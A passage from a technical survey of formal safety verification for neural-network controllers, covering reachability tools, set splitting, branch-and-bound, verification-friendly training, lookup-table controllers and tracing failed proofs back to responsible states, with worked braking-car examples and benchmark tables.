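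For the braking system, the analysis could prove cells safe only when it joined steps together. Out of 10,000 cells, it proved none safe with single steps, 384 with two joined steps and 2,669 with three. Simulations found crashes from another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. Joining more than three steps made the network too large to analyse in practice.

A lower control frequency helped even more. The share of cells left undecided fell from 38.7% at 20 readings per second to 7.4% at 10 and 3.5% at five. The slower controllers were slightly worse at braking, and simulations found 1.7% more unsafe cells at 10 readings per second and 4.4% more at five. An engineer who needs a certificate may accept that loss, since an undecided cell is little more useful than an unsafe one.

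ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues instead treat the controller as acting continuously. In each cell of the state space, they replace the network with a linear formula plus an error range, so an ordinary reachability tool can follow the continuous motion. If the motion leaves the region where they fitted the formula, they enlarge the region and fit again. This removes the separate control steps, but the result applies to an idealized controller that never holds an action constant.

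### Splitting the set

Splitting reduces the error without changing how the tool computes each step. Suppose the interval tool cuts [−1, 1] into N equal pieces and follows each one separately. After one step, a piece with centre c and half-width w has centre 0.5c and half-width 1.5w. The centres shrink as fast as the real state, and only the small half-widths grow. After five steps, the union of the pieces has a half-width of 0.79 with 10 pieces, 0.107 with 100 and 0.039 with 1,000, compared with 7.59 without splitting and a true value of 0.031.

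The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of coordinates. Cutting each coordinate into ten gives 10 pieces for this system but a million for a plant with six state variables. Longer horizons also need finer pieces. In the example, each further step requires 1.5 times as many pieces to keep their half-widths from growing. The pieces are independent, so a tool can process them in parallel. It can also cut some coordinates more finely than others.

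### Branch-and-bound on the whole loop

Splitting everything equally finely wastes work on parts that are easy to prove, so *branch-and-bound* splits only where the bounds fail to settle the question. The tool first bounds the whole problem. If this yields neither a proof nor a counterexample, it splits the problem in two and repeats the procedure on both parts.

Network verifiers have long used this method, and they can split neurons inside the network as well as its input. To split a neuron, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input z can have either sign and creates one subproblem with z ≥ 0 and another with z ≤ 0. The ReLU's output is z in the first and 0 in the second, so it no longer needs a relaxation. In the worst case, the number of subproblems grows exponentially.

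*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends the method to the whole control loop with an algorithm called CLIPPER, which represents the entire horizon as one graph. Each time step adds a copy of the controller and nodes for the nonlinear terms in the plant's equations. Network verifiers have linear bounds for standard operations, but a plant may contain functions that combine several variables, such as a speed multiplied by the cosine of a heading.

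CLIPPER encloses such a function f between two surfaces. It places a grid over the function's domain and assigns each grid point p a lower value L(p) and an upper value U(p), chosen so that the surfaces through these values enclose f everywhere. The verifier needs a single linear bound over a whole box, so CLIPPER picks a slope a and computes the offset

b = min over all grid points p of (L(p) − a·p).

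The function a·x + b lies on or below the lower surface at all grid points, and therefore everywhere between them. The upper bound works the same way with a maximum. Any slope gives a sound bound, so the algorithm can search for the tightest one.

For f(x) = x² between −1 and 1, take the grid points −1, 0 and 1. The upper bounds at these points are 1, 0 and 1. The lower bounds can be 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75, since the straight lines between them touch the curve from below. With slope 0, the linear bounds over the whole range are −0.25 ≤ x² ≤ 1, a gap of 1.25. If CLIPPER splits the range at zero, it can use slope 1 on the right half and obtain x − 0.25 ≤ x² ≤ x, which reduces the gap there to 0.25.

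The algorithm can make such a cut in the state at any time step, creating one subproblem for trajectories below the cut at that step and another for those above it. To choose between cutting a state and splitting a neuron, CLIPPER uses gradients to estimate which would improve the bound most. Akinwande and colleagues tested later cuts on two benchmarks, stopping at 96 subproblems. The final sets were 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller in volume than with cuts in the initial set alone, but the computation took 15 to 25% longer.

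They also ran CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 edition of the verification competition. Eight of the specifications hold, and the table shows how many seconds three tools took to prove them. OvertPoly is an older solver that encodes the loop as constraints with yes-or-no variables, much as Akintunde and colleagues did for the pendulum.

| Problem | State variables | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
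|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 12.0 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 562 |
| Steered vehicle | 4 | 79.1 | 13.3 | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 | no proof | unsupported |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 865.1 | 265.1 | unsupported |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 105.5 | 7.4 | unsupported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | no proof | no proof | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | no proof | no proof | unsupported |

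CLIPPER proves six of the eight problems and CORA proves five. CORA is faster on the steered vehicle and on both navigation problems. Akinwande and colleagues suspect that wrapping is the cause, because the set in these problems rotates as the vehicle turns, and CORA's zonotopes can rotate with it while CLIPPER's boxes cannot.

These proofs apply to simplified plants, in which Akinwande and colleagues replace continuous motion with discrete time steps, x′ = x + δ·ẋ for a step of length δ. The proofs therefore don't cover the approximation error or the states between steps. This simplification can change the result. Sampled runs of the discrete-time single pendulum violate the specification, yet CORA proves that the continuous version satisfies it. CORA also verifies the continuous quadrotor but finds no proof for the discrete-time version.

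### What the tools proved in the 2026 competition

The competition that Sasaki and colleagues report used the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025, and the four tools reached essentially the same verdicts. The clearest progress was in speed. For example, JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The table shows some of the harder cases and, where a tool split the initial set evenly, the number of pieces.

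| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | unknown | 67 s, 225 pieces | 825 s, 72 pieces |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller | 412 s | 135 s, 640 pieces | not verified |
| Navigation, controller trained on sets | 2.3 s | 22 s, 25 pieces | 7.6 s |

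No tool is best on every problem. CORA fails on the double pendulum but verifies the quadrotor about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach. JuliaReach can verify the quadrotor only if the starting range of each of six coordinates is cut to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the initial set's volume.

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft has to keep its speed below 0.2 m/s plus 0.002054 m/s for every metre of distance to its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the benchmark's difficulty to this nonlinear limit. The starting conditions also leave almost no margin. At the nearest starting point, 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest permitted start is 0.396 m/s, so a computed set that overestimates the speed by 2% violates the limit. JuliaReach finds a proof when the range of starting velocities is halved. Simulations suggest that the controller is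 safe on the full range too, but CORA's computed set keeps growing until it is useless.

The competition's cart with a balancing pole shows how frequent control steps make verification harder. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the specification covers 10 seconds, so the analysis spans 500 steps. CORA verified the specification only after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its original width in every coordinate.

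### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The two navigation controllers in the table have the same architecture and task, but CORA verifies one about 180 times faster than the other. The difference comes from their training. Koller and colleagues developed *set-based training* for classifiers, and *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to controllers.

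Their starting point is a standard method of reinforcement learning with two networks. An actor chooses the action, and a critic estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. Wendl and colleagues surround each state with a box of all measurements that differ from it by at most ε. They propagate the box through the actor as a zonotope and obtain a set that contains every action the actor might take. The plant receives the action at the centre c of this set. With a single action, the actor then in effect learns to maximize

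Q(s, c) − (η/ε) · ln(width of the action set),

where η sets the weight of the penalty. The first term pulls the centre towards higher reward. The second pulls all the other actions towards the centre, so each point of the set has its own gradient. A small action set means that similar states lead to similar actions, and it also leaves less error for a verifier to carry into the next step.

Other robust training methods usually search for one harmful measurement error at a time and train on it. Wendl and colleagues found that controllers trained this way resisted the kind of attack used in training, but their guaranteed worst-case performance was no better than with ordinary training. With set-based training, CORA could verify controllers under measurement errors up to nine times as large. The benefit extended beyond CORA's set representation. In a separate comparison on the navigation task,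 four tools verified the set-trained controller, though one of them, NNV, took 1,903 seconds. Only two tools verified the standard controller.

On the navigation task, ten rounds of training took 4.35 seconds instead of 2.35, and a variant that also propagates sets through the critic took 12.43 seconds. The trained controller has no guarantee until a tool verifies it. It may also act more cautiously. For example, a set-trained quadrotor controller climbed to its target height more slowly than the others.

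The one-variable example shows why a cautious controller can be easier to verify. The controller u = −kx multiplies the true state by 1 − k at each step, but the interval tool multiplies the width of its computed set by 1 + k. Lowering k from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the computed half-width after five steps from 7.59 to 1.61. However, it also raises the true half-width from 0.031 to 0.59, so the gentler controller removes only 41% of the initial deviation, compared with 97% for the stronger one.

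## Controllers that take one action per region of the state space

Limiting a controller to a finite number of decisions also makes it easier to verify. An *abstraction-based controller* divides the state space into finitely many boxes, called *policy cells*, and takes a single action throughout each one. Each cell is defined by a range of values for each state variable. For the braking car, one cell might contain all states with a distance from 8 to 10 metres and a relative velocity from −20 to −10 m/s.

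If a box of states lies inside one cell of such a controller, an analysis tool can run the network once, on any state in the cell, to get the exact action for the whole box. The tool therefore does not have to bound the network's output, and only needs to over-approximate the plant's motion.

The system x′ = x + u, with x starting between −1 and 1, shows how much this helps. Under the smooth controller u = −0.5x, the interval tool widened every piece by half at each step. If the controller instead has ten cells of width 0.2 and applies u = −0.5c throughout a cell with centre c, all the states in a cell move by the same amount, so a box inside one cell keeps its width.

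| Half-width after step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth controller, true | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| Smooth controller, interval tool with ten pieces | 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Ten-cell controller, interval tool | 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The last row is exact for the ten-cell controller. It also shows a drawback of using cells: the set never gets smaller than 0.05. The state x = 0 belongs to the cell from 0 to 0.2, where the action of −0.05 moves the state to −0.05. The next cell's action of +0.05 then moves it back to 0. The system alternates between these two states forever, while the smooth controller would have left it at rest at 0.

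### Cutting and merging boxes

At each control step, the tool looks up the action for each box and computes the box's tube and successor box. A successor box often spans several cells, so the tool splits it along the cell boundaries before looking up the next actions.

If the braking car's state space is divided into cells 2 metres long and 10 m/s wide, one cell runs from 8 to 10 metres and from −20 to −10 m/s. When a box fills this cell and the action there is a = 50, the successor box has p′ between 6.25 and 9.25 and v′ between −15 and −5. The boundaries at 8 metres and −10 m/s cut the successor box into four pieces, and the controller may take a different action on each.

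If every box split into four at each step, there would be more than a million boxes after ten steps. With four state variables, a box that crosses one boundary in each coordinate splits into 16. Tools therefore merge boxes. Kresse and colleagues replace all the boxes in a cell with the smallest single box that contains them, so there are never more boxes than cells. Their controller for the braking car divides each of the two variables into 82 intervals, giving 6,724 cells.

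The merged box can contain states that were in none of the original boxes. Suppose two boxes lie in the cell from 0 to 2 metres and −20 to −10 m/s:

- cars 0.7 to 0.8 metres behind, closing at 10 to 11 m/s
- cars 1.9 to 2.0 metres behind, closing at 18 to 19 m/s

Full braking stops all of these cars with at least 9 centimetres to spare. But the merged box also contains a car 0.7 metres behind and closing at 19 m/s, which crashes within 0.05 seconds. The proof fails because of this state, although no real car is in it.

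Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, use a more cautious rule. They merge two boxes if one contains the other, or if the two overlap or nearly touch along one coordinate and have almost the same limits in all the others. This rule would keep the two groups of cars apart. In their experiments, the number of boxes grew rapidly without merging but stayed small and stable with it.

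Merging by cell limits the number of boxes more firmly but includes more unreachable states. It also hides which earlier box a state came from, so Kresse and colleagues undo the relevant merges when a proof fails.

### Trainify and BBReach

An ordinary network with continuous outputs can take a different action at every state, so cells of constant action have to be built in from the start of training. *Trainify*, a 2022 framework that Kresse and colleagues describe as a forerunner of their work, trains the controller and chooses the cells in the same loop. It starts with a few large cells, trains a network on them and checks the result. If the check fails, it splits the cells where the failure occurred and resumes training. This is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

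Trainify checks a finite graph in which each cell is a node, with an arrow to every cell that its successor box touches. Standard model-checking software can also use this graph to test whether the system eventually reaches its goal. However, the graph treats a whole cell as reachable even if a successor box only touches its edge. The same kind of rounding made Cai and colleagues' slow car appear to advance at 12 m/s. Trainify splits failing cells without checking whether the failure is real, so it can run rounds of training on spurious failures.

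Tian and colleagues fix the grid before training. Their tool, *BBReach*, keeps the limits of each box inside its cell instead of rounding up to the whole cell. They insert an *abstraction layer* in front of an ordinary network. The layer replaces each measurement with the lower and upper limits of the interval that contains it. With intervals of width 0.1, the state (0.35, 0.25) becomes the four numbers 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. The network therefore receives the same input for every state in a cell and chooses the same action. The layer has no trainable parameters, so standard reinforcement learning works unchanged. The resulting controllers earned about as much reward as ordinary networks, and training took only a few seconds longer.

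Tian and colleagues illustrate the benefit on a system with two state variables. At the third step, Polar, a tool that encloses the network in a Taylor model, had an error interval of ±0.98 for the network and ±0.17 for the plant. At the fourth step, the intervals were ±4.47 and ±0.46. Most of the looseness came from bounding the network, which BBReach avoids.

Tian and colleagues compared the tools on 28 combinations of task and network. BBReach verified all of them, Polar verified 24, and Verisig 2.0 verified 11, though Verisig 2.0 does not support the ReLU networks that made up half of the test. Network size had little effect on BBReach's running time. On a cruise-control task with six state variables, they enlarged the network from three layers of 20 units to four layers of 100. BBReach took about 15 seconds in both cases, while Polar's time rose from 84 to 677 seconds and Verisig 2.0's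 from 113 to 2,617.

However, BBReach analysed networks trained with the abstraction layer, while the other two tools analysed ordinary networks of the same size. The comparison therefore shows the advantage of designing a controller for verification, and BBReach cannot analyse an ordinary network that is already trained. It can also be slower when the network is small and the cells are fine. For a cart with a rotating weight, it took 133 seconds on one processor core, while Polar took 45. BBReach spends nearly all its time computing the plant's motion, which it must do separately for every box.

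Kresse and colleagues mention two later extensions. One lets the action vary linearly within each cell, so larger cells are enough, and the other computes probabilities of failure.

### Differentiable Weightless Controllers

Kresse and colleagues repair *differentiable weightless controllers* (DWCs), which Kresse and Lampert designed for small, low-power chips (*Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, 2026). DWCs adapt a classification network built from lookup tables (Bacellar, Susskind and colleagues, *Differentiable Weightless Neural Networks*, 2024). "Weightless" means that the network looks up stored bits instead of multiplying its inputs by weights. A DWC computes an action in four stages.

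1. **Thermometer encoding.** The controller compares each measurement with a fixed list of thresholds and produces a 1 for every threshold the measurement has reached and a 0 for every other. With thresholds at −30, −20, −10 and 0 m/s, a relative velocity of −15 becomes 1100. So does every other velocity between −20 and −10. The later stages receive only these bits, which makes the thresholds the boundaries of the policy cells.
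2. **Lookup tables.** Each table reads six bits and uses them as the address of one of its 64 stored bits, which becomes its output. It can therefore represent any yes-or-no function of six bits. A smaller table with two inputs might read "p is at least 4" and "v is at least −20", and store a 0 at address 11 and a 1 everywhere else. Its output is then 1 whenever the gap is short or the car is closing fast. DWCs usually have two layers of tables, and the second layer reads the outputs of the first.
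3. **Bit count.** The controller counts the 1s in the last layer. The braking car's controller has 128 tables there, so the count s is between 0 and 128 and the controller has at most 129 different actions. If an action has several components, such as thrust in two directions, each component has its own group of tables.
4. **Action table.** A last table converts the count into an action. For the braking car, its entries come from the formula u = α(s/128 − ½) + β, where training sets α and β, and the acceleration is a = 100u. If α = 2 and β = 0, a count of 96 gives u = 0.5 and an acceleration of 50 m/s².

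Training has to find the stored bits and choose which bits each table reads. Reinforcement learning normally adjusts a network by following gradients, but a small change in a measurement usually changes no bits, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Bacellar and colleagues replace the true gradient with an estimate, or *surrogate gradient*. A simple way to estimate it is to flip one of a table's input bits and record how the output changes. Their *extended finite difference* method also uses the entries at all the table's other addresses.

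According to *WARP Logic Neural Networks* (2026), this estimate is inaccurate and makes training unstable in deep models, but a two-layer network is not deep. Kresse and Lampert replace only the controller with lookup tables. The critic remains an ordinary network because it is used only during training.

A finished DWC is an exact logic circuit with a finite list of actions, so an engineer can add a small circuit that corrects the action only in chosen cells. This is its advantage over a network behind an abstraction layer, which would work equally well for the reachability analysis alone.

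### The price in performance and in cells

Kresse and Lampert trained DWCs on five simulated robots and compared them with ordinary floating-point networks. The table gives the median total reward over ten trained controllers of each kind.

| Task | Floating-point network | DWC |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,600 | 5,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,500 | 7,500 |
| Hopper | 2,800 | 3,100 |
| Humanoid | 6,200 | 6,100 |
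| Walker2d | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The DWCs match the ordinary networks on every task except HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, where they also learn to run, but more slowly. Kresse and Lampert attribute the gap to the size of the controller. When they increased the number of tables per layer from 1,024 to 16,384 and the number of thresholds per measurement from 63 to 255, the median reward rose above 10,300.

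These results come from the soft actor-critic training algorithm. The comparison is more mixed with two other algorithms, DDPG and PPO. With DDPG, DWCs earned a reward of 1,200 on Humanoid, compared with 1,700 for ordinary networks. With PPO, DWCs did better than ordinary networks on Ant (1,600 against 700) but worse on Walker2d (1,300 against 2,400). Training a DWC also takes longer, up to 7.7 times as long on Humanoid.

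With 1,024 tables per layer, the finished circuits choose an action in two or three clock cycles and use about two billionths of a joule. This figure leaves out the comparisons with the thresholds, which can need more hardware than the rest of the controller. In *Implementation and Analysis of Thermometer Encoding in DWN FPGA Accelerators*, Mecik and Kumm (2025) found that including the comparisons multiplied the number of lookup tables by up to 3.2 in a classifier for particle physics.

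For verification, the number of cells is the larger problem. A variable with B thresholds has B + 1 intervals, and the total number of cells is the product of these interval counts over all variables. In the spacecraft docking task of Kresse and colleagues, each of the four state variables has 161 thresholds, which makes 162⁴, or about 690 million cells. The controller's 2,048 lookup tables, which hold 16 kilobytes in total, determine the action for every cell, so it does not have to store each one separately. The reachability tool processes only the cells that its computed sets enter, but those sets can still cover a great many cells, and halving the width of every interval would multiply the total by 16.

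A controller that performs well on a complicated robot may therefore still be impractical to verify. Humanoid has 376 measurements with 63 thresholds each, so the grid has 64³⁷⁶ cells, a number with 680 digits. Kresse and colleagues prove safety only for plants with two or four state variables.

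## What a failed proof shows, and which states are responsible

When a computed set overlaps the unsafe set, the proof fails, but an engineer cannot tell from the overlap alone what to change. If a real trajectory leads from the initial set into the unsafe set, a better controller may prevent it. If the overlap is spurious, it comes from loose bounds or merged boxes, and a tighter computation would remove it.

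The initial set can also be the problem. Suppose the braking car may start 8 to 10 metres behind the one in front, closing at 38 to 42 m/s. Stopping from 42 m/s takes 8.82 metres, so a car that starts 8 metres behind at that speed crashes under every controller, and the proof can succeed only with a smaller initial set.

Benchmarks can come close to this. In the airplane problem of Sasaki and colleagues, the three orientation angles must stay between −1 and 1 radian, and the permitted starting angles go up to exactly 1. CORA took 6.8 seconds to find a run that violates the specification. The run proves that this controller fails, but not that another controller could do better.

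### Looking for a real trajectory

CORA recomputes a simulated collision with guaranteed bounds, because a simulation alone doesn't prove that the collision happens. JuliaReach likewise picks a single starting point and follows it with the same bounds it uses for sets, which produces a thin tube around the real trajectory. If the whole tube is outside the safe set at some moment, the violation is real, but if the tube only crosses the boundary, the real trajectory may still be inside the safe set.

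Real violations are often quick to find. In one benchmark of Sasaki and colleagues, networks advise a pilot every second how to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot can respond with several accelerations. CORA tested four starting descent rates, first with a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration and then with one who always chooses the worst. It proved three of the eight cases safe and found violations in the other five, each in less than 0.07 seconds. At a starting descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, the aircraft stay apart with the middle acceleration but not with the worst. Whether a counterexample exists therefore depends partly on the behaviour the analysis allows outside the controller, such as the pilot's response.

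*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a way to filter out spurious counterexamples. A falsifier for neural networks generates a candidate counterexample, and a simulator runs it in the actual model of the system. If the trajectory misses the unsafe set, the method marks the counterexample as spurious, removes it from the set of initial states and searches again. It stops when it finds a real counterexample or runs out of time or memory. Running out of either does not prove that the remaining initial states are safe.

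Showing that a failure is spurious is much harder. Kresse and colleagues trained a controller to steer a car past two obstacles and simulated 1,000 runs from random starting states, all of them safe. This shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of the starting states are unsafe. The reachability analysis nevertheless failed at the third control step. To obtain a proof, they changed the controller's actions in a few policy cells. The simulated runs had almost never visited several of these regions, and Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the simulations missed rare behaviour there or the bounds were too loose. Splitting the set or joining several steps can settle such a case, but only if the overlap disappears.

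### Undoing a merge

Merging boxes can cause spurious failures, and a tool can check for this directly. In the earlier example with two groups of cars in one policy cell, the merged box failed only because it included a car that was in neither group.

Whenever Kresse and colleagues' tool merges boxes, it records which boxes from the previous step may have contributed. If the merged box fails, the tool goes back to those *parent boxes* and repeats the step without merging. In the example, this gives the two original groups. Both can stop in time, so the failure disappears.

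The tool then adds the time step and the policy cell to the *merge mask*, a list of places where it must no longer merge boxes. Without this list, the next forward pass would merge the same boxes and fail again. The tool repeats only the part of the computation that led to the failure, so it can keep merging everywhere else.

If some of the separate boxes still fail, merging was not the only cause of the failure. These boxes may still contain unreachable states, for example because the tool put an upright box around a tilted set. Kresse and colleagues treat such boxes as failures that need repair, because the controller cannot be certified while the overlap remains.

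### The collision and its cause

Even when the collision is real, the last action before it may have been the best one available. Suppose the braking car's controller brakes fully when the gap is under 6 metres and coasts (a = 0) otherwise. The car starts with a gap of 9 metres, closing at 40 m/s. The equations of motion from the first section give the following run.

| Time (s) | State | Action | Gap needed to stop | Margin |
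|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = 9, v = −40 | coast | 8 m | 1 m |
| 0.1 | p = 5, v = −40 | brake fully | 8 m | −3 m |
| 0.2 | p = 1.5, v = −30 | brake fully | 4.5 m | −3 m |

The car collides about 0.055 seconds after the last reading, while braking as hard as it can. No other action at 0.1 or 0.2 seconds would have prevented the collision, so the decision to coast at the start is responsible. If the car had braked fully from the start, it would have stopped closing in with 1 metre to spare. Any braking above about 72.5 m/s² in the first step would have left it able to stop.

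A simple safety filter that blocks every action leading to a collision before the next reading would not have saved this car. At 9 metres it allows coasting, because the gap is still 5 metres at the next reading. At 5 metres it allows full braking. At 1.5 metres every action causes a collision, so the filter can't prevent one.

The filter would have to check three steps ahead to reject the coasting decision, and further ahead at higher speeds. Stopping from 140 m/s takes 1.4 seconds, so a collision can become unavoidable 14 control steps before it happens.

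### The losing set

The decision responsible for a collision is the one that moves the system from a state where safety is still possible to one where it is not. To make this precise, control theorists call a set C of safe states *controlled invariant* if every state in C has at least one available action that

- keeps the system out of the unsafe set during the whole control step, and
- brings it to a state that is again in C.

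A controller that always chooses such an action can stay in C forever. The largest set with this property is the *maximal controlled invariant set*, called the *viability kernel* in viability theory and the *winning region* in the theory of safety games. The losing set contains all the other states. For the braking car, the stopping condition p > v²/200 separates the two sets.

The losing set depends on the available actions. With half the braking power, the car would need v²/100 metres to stop, so at 40 m/s the losing set would extend to 16 metres instead of 8.

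In principle, one can compute the losing set by working outward from the unsafe set. Each round adds the states from which every action leads either to a collision during the next step or to a state already in the set. For cars closing at 40 m/s, the first round adds all gaps up to 3.5 metres. The next three rounds extend this to 6, 7.5 and 8 metres, after which the boundary stops moving. Higher closing speeds need more rounds, roughly one for every 10 m/s.

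This works for the car because full braking is always the best action and the boundary has a simple formula. For most plants, each round requires checking every action at infinitely many states, and the boundary can become more complicated each time. The rounds may also never end. The undecidability result of Henzinger and colleagues rules out an algorithm that works for all hybrid systems, and the Hamilton-Jacobi method needs a grid that quickly becomes too large.

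Kresse and colleagues therefore work with a part of the losing set, which at first may contain only the unsafe states. The tool adds a box if every action available for repair leads only to boxes already in this part. It then tries to prove the same for the whole policy cell around the box. So the tool never marks a state as losing if those actions could still keep the system safe forever. But it can miss losing states, so an action that looks safe for one step may still lead to a later collision.

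### Working backwards from the unsafe set

A tool can also look for the responsible states by working backwards from the unsafe set to the states that lead there. In *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022) distinguish two sets of such states. The *backreachable set* contains the states from which at least one permitted action leads to the unsafe set, and the *backprojection set* contains those from which the actual controller's action leads there. Both differ from the losing set, which contains only states where every choice of actions fails.

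The coasting controller shows the difference. The table gives the gaps at which a car closing at 40 m/s collides within two control steps.

| Actions considered | Gaps that end in a collision |
|---|---|
| The worst permitted actions | up to 10 m |
| The coasting controller's actions | up to 7.5 m |
| The best permitted actions | up to 6 m |

Over a longer time, even the best actions cannot prevent a crash if the gap is 8 metres or less. The coasting controller crashes from any distance at this speed, because it coasts until the gap is below 6 metres, when it is too late to stop. Repairing the controller could therefore prevent only the crashes that start from gaps of more than 8 metres.

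Working backwards from a target is difficult because a neural network usually has no inverse. The coasting controller outputs a = 0 for every gap of 6 metres or more, so the gap can't be recovered from that action. Albool and Shoukry (2026) note in *BernBRS* that the states leading to a target can also form a non-convex set or several separate pieces.

The tools that bound networks also need a region of input states to start from, and in a backward computation this region is the unknown. Rober and colleagues get around this for linear plants in three stages:

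1. Ignore the network and enclose all the states from which some permitted action reaches the target.
2. Compute linear bounds on the network over this region.
3. Keep only the states from which an action within these bounds reaches the target.

The first region is often large, which makes the bounds on the network loose. Cutting it into pieces tightens the bounds for the current step, but when the tool goes back another step, it has to replace the bounds for each piece with looser ones that hold for the whole set. Rober and colleagues therefore also cut up the target and trace each piece back separately, which keeps the sets smaller at every step. With the same computing time, using both kinds of cut reduced the error nearly tenfold compared with using either alone.

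### Combining forward and backward analysis

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) extends backward analysis to nonlinear plants with disturbances. Disturbances can give one state several possible successors, so the paper uses different backward sets for safety and for reaching the goal.

To prove safety, the tool needs every state that *may* reach the unsafe set under some disturbance. An over-approximation is sound here because no state outside it can reach the unsafe set in the given number of steps. To prove that the system reaches its goal, the tool needs states that *must* get there under every disturbance. This requires an under-approximation, which contains only such states. An earlier outline of the method, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues,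 2026), defined only the "must" version and used it for both purposes. Under that definition, a state from which the system crashes under only some disturbances would not count as dangerous.

To compute the over-approximation, the tool writes the network and an enclosure of the plant's equations as constraints. A solver then finds the lowest and highest value of each coordinate for which the next state can lie in the target. These bounds form a box, which is loose at first because the enclosure has to hold over the plant's whole operating domain. The tool then repeats the calculation with the box as the new, smaller domain until the improvement is negligible.

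On an attitude control problem with six state variables, this repetition reduced the volume of the box by a factor of about 200. The final box was more than 2,900 times smaller than the one computed by an earlier tool, HyBReach-MILP, and took less time to compute. HyBReach-MILP often reached the time limit, which accounts for part of the difference.

The most successful under-approximation method samples points inside the over-approximation, keeps those whose successors all land in the target, and looks for the largest box that fits between them. The samples guarantee nothing about the states in between, so a forward analysis must then prove that the whole box leads into the target.

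FABRIC combines these backward sets with ordinary forward analysis. To prove safety over T steps, it computes F steps forwards from the initial set and B steps backwards from the unsafe set, with F + B = T. The system is safe if none of the forward sets overlaps the unsafe set and the last forward set overlaps none of the backward sets. Each computation covers only part of the horizon, so errors have fewer steps over which to build up.

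The table shows how many seconds this took for the largest controller in each of three problems. A single forward analysis can prove both safety and arrival at the goal, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| Problem | Steps forwards + backwards | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, safety | FABRIC, goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
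| Steered vehicle | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

For the steered vehicle, replacing three of the 50 forward steps makes each proof about seven times as fast. The two proofs together take 793 seconds, which is 3.7 times as fast as forward analysis. With the two smaller controllers, the speedup is about 2.2 times. On the attitude problem, FABRIC is 1.7 times as fast when proving safety alone, but takes twice as long to prove both properties. On the easy cart problem, the extra work is not worthwhile.

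Akinwande and colleagues chose the split between forward and backward steps by hand. They modelled their plants in discrete time, so the proofs do not cover the states between time steps.

Backward analysis becomes much harder with more inputs. Albool and Shoukry compute an under-approximation and an over-approximation together for networks with polynomial activation functions. Their tool estimates how much each neuron contributes to the gap between the lower and upper bounds, then splits the neuron or input where a split should reduce the gap most. On some small networks with two inputs, the under-approximation covered at least 97% of the true set. On image classifiers with hundreds or thousands of inputs, it covered between 2% and 85%. An adapted version of Rober and colleagues' approach found no under-approximation in any of the 108 classifier runs, and in 105 of them its over-approximation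 was the entire input region.

Albool and Shoukry also used the method to study why a simulated two-legged robot falls. The robot, which has 17 state variables, fell in eight of 50 runs. For five of these falls, they went back as many as 20 control steps, or one second, and computed which states near the recorded one lead to the fall. They used a linear approximation of the robot's motion along the recorded run and joined 20 copies of the controller and plant into a network 40 layers deep. The guarantees hold only for this approximation, which can become inaccurate when a foot touches or leaves the ground.

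### Following the parent boxes back

The forward analysis records where each box came from, so Kresse and colleagues can trace failing boxes back without inverting the controller. Once the tool has undone the relevant merges, each failing box has a single chain of parents back to the initial set.

Suppose the coasting car starts 8.9 to 9.1 metres behind, closing at 39.5 to 40.5 m/s, and no cell boundary cuts the boxes along the way. The chain then looks like this:

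| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Can full braking still prevent a collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 to 9.1 | 39.5 to 40.5 | Yes, for every car |
| 0.1 | 4.85 to 5.15 | 39.5 to 40.5 | No, for none |
| 0.2 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 29.5 to 30.5 | No, for none |

The proof fails at the last box, but no car in its parent box can stop in time either. Even the slowest and most distant car there needs 7.8 metres to stop, which is more than it has. At the first box, the car with the least room needs 8.2 metres and has 8.9, so it can still stop. The controller therefore has to act differently at the first box.

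The last column uses the stopping condition, which a tool does not have for most plants. Kresse and colleagues' tool instead looks for actions from each box that keep the system safe for the required number of steps. If it finds none, it moves back to the parent box, where the required number is one step higher. If it finds none even from the initial box, it returns "unknown". The initial set may contain lost states, but the bounds may also be too loose or the search may have tried too few actions.

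Following the chain takes much less computation than a full backward analysis, but it does not cover states that the forward analysis never reached. A parent box can also contain states that do not lead to the failure, because only part of its successor set may end up in the failing box. A new action for the parent's policy cell affects those states too, so it has to be safe for all of them.

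## Turning a failure into a constraint on future behaviour

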